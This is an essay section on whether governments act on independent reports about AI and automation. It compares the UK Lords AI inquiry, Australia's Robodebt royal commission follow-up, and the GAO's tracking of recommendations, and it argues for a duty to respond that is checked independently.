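The agencies investigating OpenAI chose to act, using powers they already had. No law obliged any of them to answer METR's report or the UN panel's brief, and most assessments are in the same position once they come out. When a government does take up a report, seven things can follow:

1. It replies in writing.
2. It accepts or rejects each recommendation.
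3. It names a *follow-up owner*, the person or body responsible for acting on the findings and reporting on progress.
4. It provides money.
5. It sets a deadline.
6. It publishes a record of progress.
7. Somebody other than the owner checks the work later.

Governments often manage the first two steps, because a reply takes officials a few weeks and commits nobody to much. They usually run into trouble at the third or fifth step, when a particular minister would have to promise a result by a set date. A duty to respond normally covers only the reply and the decisions on individual recommendations.

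### The House of Lords inquiry on AI

An AI committee appointed by the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* in April 2018. Parliament, not ministers, commissioned the work. Baroness Stowell, then leader of the Lords, said that departments "aim" to answer such reports within two months (Hansard, 2015), but this is a convention, not a legal duty. *Government response to the International Agreements Committee (IAC) scrutiny report*, a UK Parliament procedural note on another Lords committee, states that the government has no obligation to respond.

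The government answered the AI inquiry on time, in June 2018. BEIS's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), from the business department, reprints the committee's 74 recommendations with answers beneath them, so it looks thorough. Several of the answers avoid the question:

- The committee wanted yearly reports to Parliament on progress. The department replied that reporting followed the "standard Industrial Strategy governance structures", which might change later.
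- The committee wanted a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The department described its new institutions and a funding package of up to £0.95 billion, but did not mention a summit.
- The committee wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators had enough resources. The department listed two pots of money, of £10 million and £9 million, and left out the audit office.
- The committee wanted it to be clear who "around the Cabinet table" was responsible for AI policy. The answer beneath that group of recommendations was about the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre.

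The department also admitted that it had only partly answered, or had not answered, nine recommendations about the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation because it was still setting the centre up. That was a fair reason for delay, but the department gave no date for a fuller answer.

A committee of this kind normally dissolves when it reports, but the Lords had just introduced a procedure for returning to old inquiries. Two ministers appeared before the chamber's Liaison Committee in October 2020, more than two years after the original committee had asked who was in charge. Responsibility was still divided among several people. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), the science minister, Amanda Solloway, said she had asked for a chart of responsibilities because she "was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". The digital minister,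 Caroline Dinenage, agreed that the chart looked complicated but considered the spread of responsibilities a strength.

The follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out in December 2020. Its main demand was a Cabinet committee, whose first task would be to commission a five-year AI strategy (UK Parliament, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report*, 2020). It also called for a chief data officer and national standards for ethical AI. The government replied on 22 February 2021 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Committee*). It refused the Cabinet committee but promised a national AI strategy, which it published that September.

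Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original inquiry, reviewed the results in a May 2022 debate and judged that "the evidence of success is clearly mixed" (Hansard, 2022). He praised the strategy but complained of little recent progress on *data trusts*, a proposed way for organisations to share data under agreed rules. The government had also published a transparency standard for public-sector algorithms without any apparent way to make departments comply.

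The committee deserves only part of the credit for the strategy, because the government's own AI Council had also recommended one. Ministers had avoided the question of who was responsible for AI policy in 2018, but in 2021 they had to refuse a specific proposal in public, which they would probably never have had to do without the second inquiry.

Between September 2024 and early March 2026, departments missed the recommended response time for 29 Lords committee reports, according to a ministerial answer in House of Lords (2026). A House of Commons committee reported on AI governance in May 2024, and its successor published the government's reply in January 2025, in Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025). A general election accounts for some of that delay. By 2024, Baroness Stowell, who had explained the two-month aim in 2015, was chairing a Lords committee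 that had reported on large language models. In UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, she called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating".

### Australia's Robodebt commission

Robodebt was an automated way of raising debts against welfare recipients. It did not use machine learning, and a spreadsheet could have done the calculation. ACOSS, Australia's main welfare advocacy group, explains in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025) that between 2015 and 2020 the government averaged people's annual income over fortnights to work out what they supposedly owed.

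Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would assume she had earned that much in every fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and demand money back. ACOSS says more than 400,000 people were harmed.

The Robodebt royal commission could compel witnesses and documents, a power New York's task force had lacked. Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered a 990-page report in July 2023. The government tabled its response more than four months later, The Canberra Times reported in *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission*. Ministers agreed, or agreed in principle, to all 56 recommendations and provided A$22.1 million over four years to carry them out, according to the Australian Government's *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*.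 ACOSS counts 57 recommendations, apparently including the commission's closing call to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents, which the government did not accept.

A year later, ministers announced in Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* that they had fully implemented 28 of the recommendations. They also published a row for each one in Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), which is more than most governments do. Several rows are less reassuring than the total:

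| What the commission recommended | What the government undertook to do | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Circulate legal advice with new policy proposals | Give Cabinet summaries of the legal issues | Implemented |
| Consider a reference group on customers' experience | Write service design standards | Ongoing |
| More support from social workers | Follow a strategy that dates from 2021 and explore other ways of providing support | Ongoing |
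| Consider a consistent legal framework for automation | Consider opportunities for such a framework | Ongoing |
| Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Consider setting up or expanding one | Ongoing |

"Implemented" here means that the government did what it had committed to do, which sometimes differed from what Holmes had recommended. Ministers argued that short summaries of legal advice would help them more than the full documents. That may be true, but a summary still lets officials choose what ministers see, and officials had kept legal advice against Robodebt out of the proposal that went to Cabinet.

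The two recommendations on automated decisions matter most for AI, because they would cover any system an agency uses. Their wording was weak, because Holmes asked the government only to "consider" a legal framework, and it could accept that in good faith without ever passing a law. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), published that August, the department was still "considering the development" of a framework.

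In March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advised officials who commission new legislation that a system making administrative decisions under legislation needs express legal authority. This addresses one of Robodebt's faults, the lack of a legal basis, but does not give people a right to an explanation or a review. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July the government announced the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. The Attorney-General was then responsible for the recommendation, but there was apparently still no deadline.

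In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, lost patience and introduced her own bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill as the framework the commission had recommended. The bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. OPAX, a parliamentary tracker, recorded no votes on the bill beyond its introduction (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

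The following month, Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department was about to resume some automated welfare penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. The department said it was changing the software and improving training, but advocates objected that it had not shown it had fixed the problem. These penalties belong to a different scheme from Robodebt, but an audit body like the one Holmes proposed could have tested the system before it restarted.

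The commission did much better on matters an agency could settle by itself. Services Australia, which pays benefits, reported in the Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* that it had implemented 25 of its 26 recommendations. It had asked an independent body to give final assurance on 11 of these, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on its word.

Holding individuals responsible took longer. Holmes put her referrals in a sealed chapter, and the Public Service Commission began inquiries into 16 people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate, then reversed that decision after its inspector recommended a review. ACOSS (2025) complained that, ten years after Robodebt began, no one responsible had been publicly held accountable in a way that delivered justice. The anti-corruption process ended in March 2026. In *NACC's report on Robodebt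 is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney MP was still asking the government to release the sealed chapter.

### An auditor that keeps its own list

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. When it makes a recommendation, the head of the agency has 180 days by law to tell congressional committees what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO then lists the recommendation on its website with a status and a dated note. GAO staff decide when to close it, whereas Australian departments could mostly mark their own work as finished.

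GAO measures the share of its recommendations that have been implemented after four years, because many changes take that long. In recent years its annual performance reports have put that share at roughly 70% to 80%, against a target of 80%. This is high, but GAO's recommendations are often narrow, and agencies comment on the drafts. The rate would probably fall if GAO mainly proposed new regulators. Auditors with a target also have some reason to recommend changes that agencies are likely to make.

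GAO does not appear to publish a separate rate for AI, and the examples below are too few to supply one.

| Date of report | Recommendation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Army should write its own guidance on buying AI after the Defense Department issues general guidance | Open; in July 2026 the Army expected to update its plans |
| December 2023 | The White House budget office should issue the AI guidance that federal law requires | Open at its May 2024 update |
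| April 2026 | Four agencies should collect lessons from their AI purchases | Open; all four agreed |

GAO's list shows that the recommendation to the Army is one of three still open from the same report. As worded, it depends on another office acting first, which is a common cause of delay. According to GAO, the budget office agreed with the recommendation it received, but that recommendation stayed open. The purchasing recommendations in the newest of the three GAO reports, from April, are too recent for their open status to mean much. GAO also told a House subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs had yet to act on a recommendation to update its inventory of AI systems and 26 others on managing its technology.

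An agency can go years without meeting even a statutory duty to report. Federal agencies must list their AI systems annually, but the Small Business Administration published no list from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It published its first in March 2026. The requirement did little until an auditor checked compliance, though it did give the auditor a clear breach to cite.

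A change of government can also remove the task. By GAO's count, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set more than 100 requirements for agencies, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. New York's mayor had abolished the algorithms officer's post in the same way. GAO's list survives such changes because GAO works for Congress, not the president, and the recommendation to the budget office was based on a statute.

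### How often governments carry out inquiries' recommendations

Nobody knows what share of British public inquiries' recommendations has been carried out, because without formal tracking it is hard to tell which ones were. *The future of public inquiries* (Warwick, 2024) cites a count by the Institute for Government, a think tank, of 2,625 recommendations between 1990 and 2017.

The institute's best-known finding is that parliamentary committees fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries. *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government* (Kirkaldy, 2017) also reported that the inquiries had cost £639 million. The figure of six measures how often committees checked, though people sometimes treat it as a success rate. Governments may have acted on many of the other 62 inquiries without a committee looking. Emma Norris, who wrote the institute's study, told the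 Lords in oral evidence published by UK Parliament that monitoring was ad hoc but that inquiries do lead to change, citing enhanced criminal-record checks.

Famous inquiries have had mixed results. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* credits the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil-platform disaster with changing how companies and regulators ran offshore operations. By contrast, an inquiry into the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers, but the inquest into the London bombings of July 2005 noted that nobody had carried this out. Because these cases are memorable, they are weak evidence of what happens to a typical recommendation.

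Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 does not require anyone to respond to an inquiry's recommendations. Emma Ireton, a legal scholar, explains in Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* that recommendations are deliberately non-binding so that elected officials remain responsible for decisions. That is a good argument against making governments obey a report, but a weaker one against making them answer it, because a minister who has to explain a refusal is more accountable to voters than one who can stay silent.

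An inquiry also cannot press governments to act after it has reported. A Lords committee pointed out in UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* that an inquiry ceases to exist when it reports, and proposed a new parliamentary committee to monitor what governments do next. Some former chairs have continued to press ministers themselves, which Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* called admirable but a sign of weaknesses in the system. After its 2009 bushfires, the Australian state of Victoria appointed Neil Comrie, a former police chief, to monitor how agencies carried out the royal commission's recommendations.

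### Who follows up independent work

No one is obliged to reply to an independent report, so someone has to volunteer to pursue its findings, most obviously its authors. Raji and Buolamwini retested facial analysis software a year after the first study, and ACOSS has kept count of the Robodebt recommendations. Such work takes time away from new research, and funders and journals may find a second test less interesting than the first. Authors who keep pressing come to look like campaigners, which can make officials trust them less. Raji and Buolamwini also had to defend their retest against Amazon's attacks.

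Legislators can turn findings into a bill, as Phil Ting did in California with the ACLU's test. For Chaney, this mostly takes staff time and political capital, but an independent member usually can't get a bill passed without the government's support. Legislators also choose the findings that suit them, and they may lose interest or be voted out.

Courts have much more power. Legal action had ended Robodebt before the royal commission began. In its full response, the Australian Government accepted that checks inside government should have stopped the scheme "long before the Federal Court found it unlawful". But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, and that person has to know there is something to challenge. Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) considers how citizens would discover that an agency had used automation at all. As a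 tribunal member in 2017, Carney ruled that Robodebt debts had no proper legal basis. The department did not appeal, so the rulings attracted little notice, and the government did not renew his appointment. The scheme ran for more than two years after that.

Journalists can embarrass a government into answering, but they cannot make it produce documents, and their editors turn to other stories. New York had set AI goals, but City & State could not find out how many it had met. A funder can pay someone to follow a subject for longer. Eric Schmidt did this for the National Security Commission on AI by funding its private successor. Few authors have such a backer, and the arrangement also tied the follow-up to a donor with investments in the field. Gladstone AI's report had neither a rich backer nor anyone in government responsible for following up on it.

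### Paper compliance or silence

Critics of a duty to respond can point to these cases. The British government answered 74 recommendations in two months but avoided some of the most important ones. Australian ministers recorded a recommendation as implemented after replacing it with a milder one. Officials who must produce a reply may put their effort into the wording, and the press may see a table of completed items and conclude that the problem is over. Even a convention takes work to enforce. According to Civil Service World's *'Repeat offender' DLUHC rapped for slow responses to committee reports*, a Commons committee spent a "disproportionate amount of time and energy" chasing the housing department, which had missed the deadline for responding to all seven of the committee's reports that session.

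The argument for a duty to respond is that even an evasive answer is more useful to critics than silence. Clement-Jones could question ministers in 2020 about commitments they had made in 2018, and anyone can compare Holmes's recommendations with what the government agreed to do. There is no similar record of government commitments for Gladstone's plan.

Comparing success rates will not settle the argument. GAO's rate is high partly because its recommendations are modest, and there is no rate for British inquiries. Robodebt offers a fairer comparison, since the same government answered all the recommendations in the same format. The benefits agency finished nearly everything within its own control, while the legal framework for automation was still unfinished three years after the report. A public record probably helped get the agency's work done, although the scandal alone might have been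 enough. The record did not overcome the government's reluctance to legislate, but it made the delay easy to see, and Chaney could cite the exact recommendations her bill would carry out.

On balance, a duty to respond seems worth having if someone other than the department responding decides when the work is finished. GAO's arrangement meets that condition, as did Victoria's monitor. The yearly reports under California's SB 53 do not, because no one has to respond to them. Independent checking costs money, and an auditor can be too strict or misunderstand a technical system, but without it departments would judge their own work.

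Authors can make their recommendations harder to accept without acting on them. Holmes could have asked for a named minister to introduce a bill by a certain date. The government might have refused, and some commissioners would prefer vague acceptance to a clear refusal. But if the government had refused in 2023, parliament would have learned three years earlier that it might need to write the bill itself.
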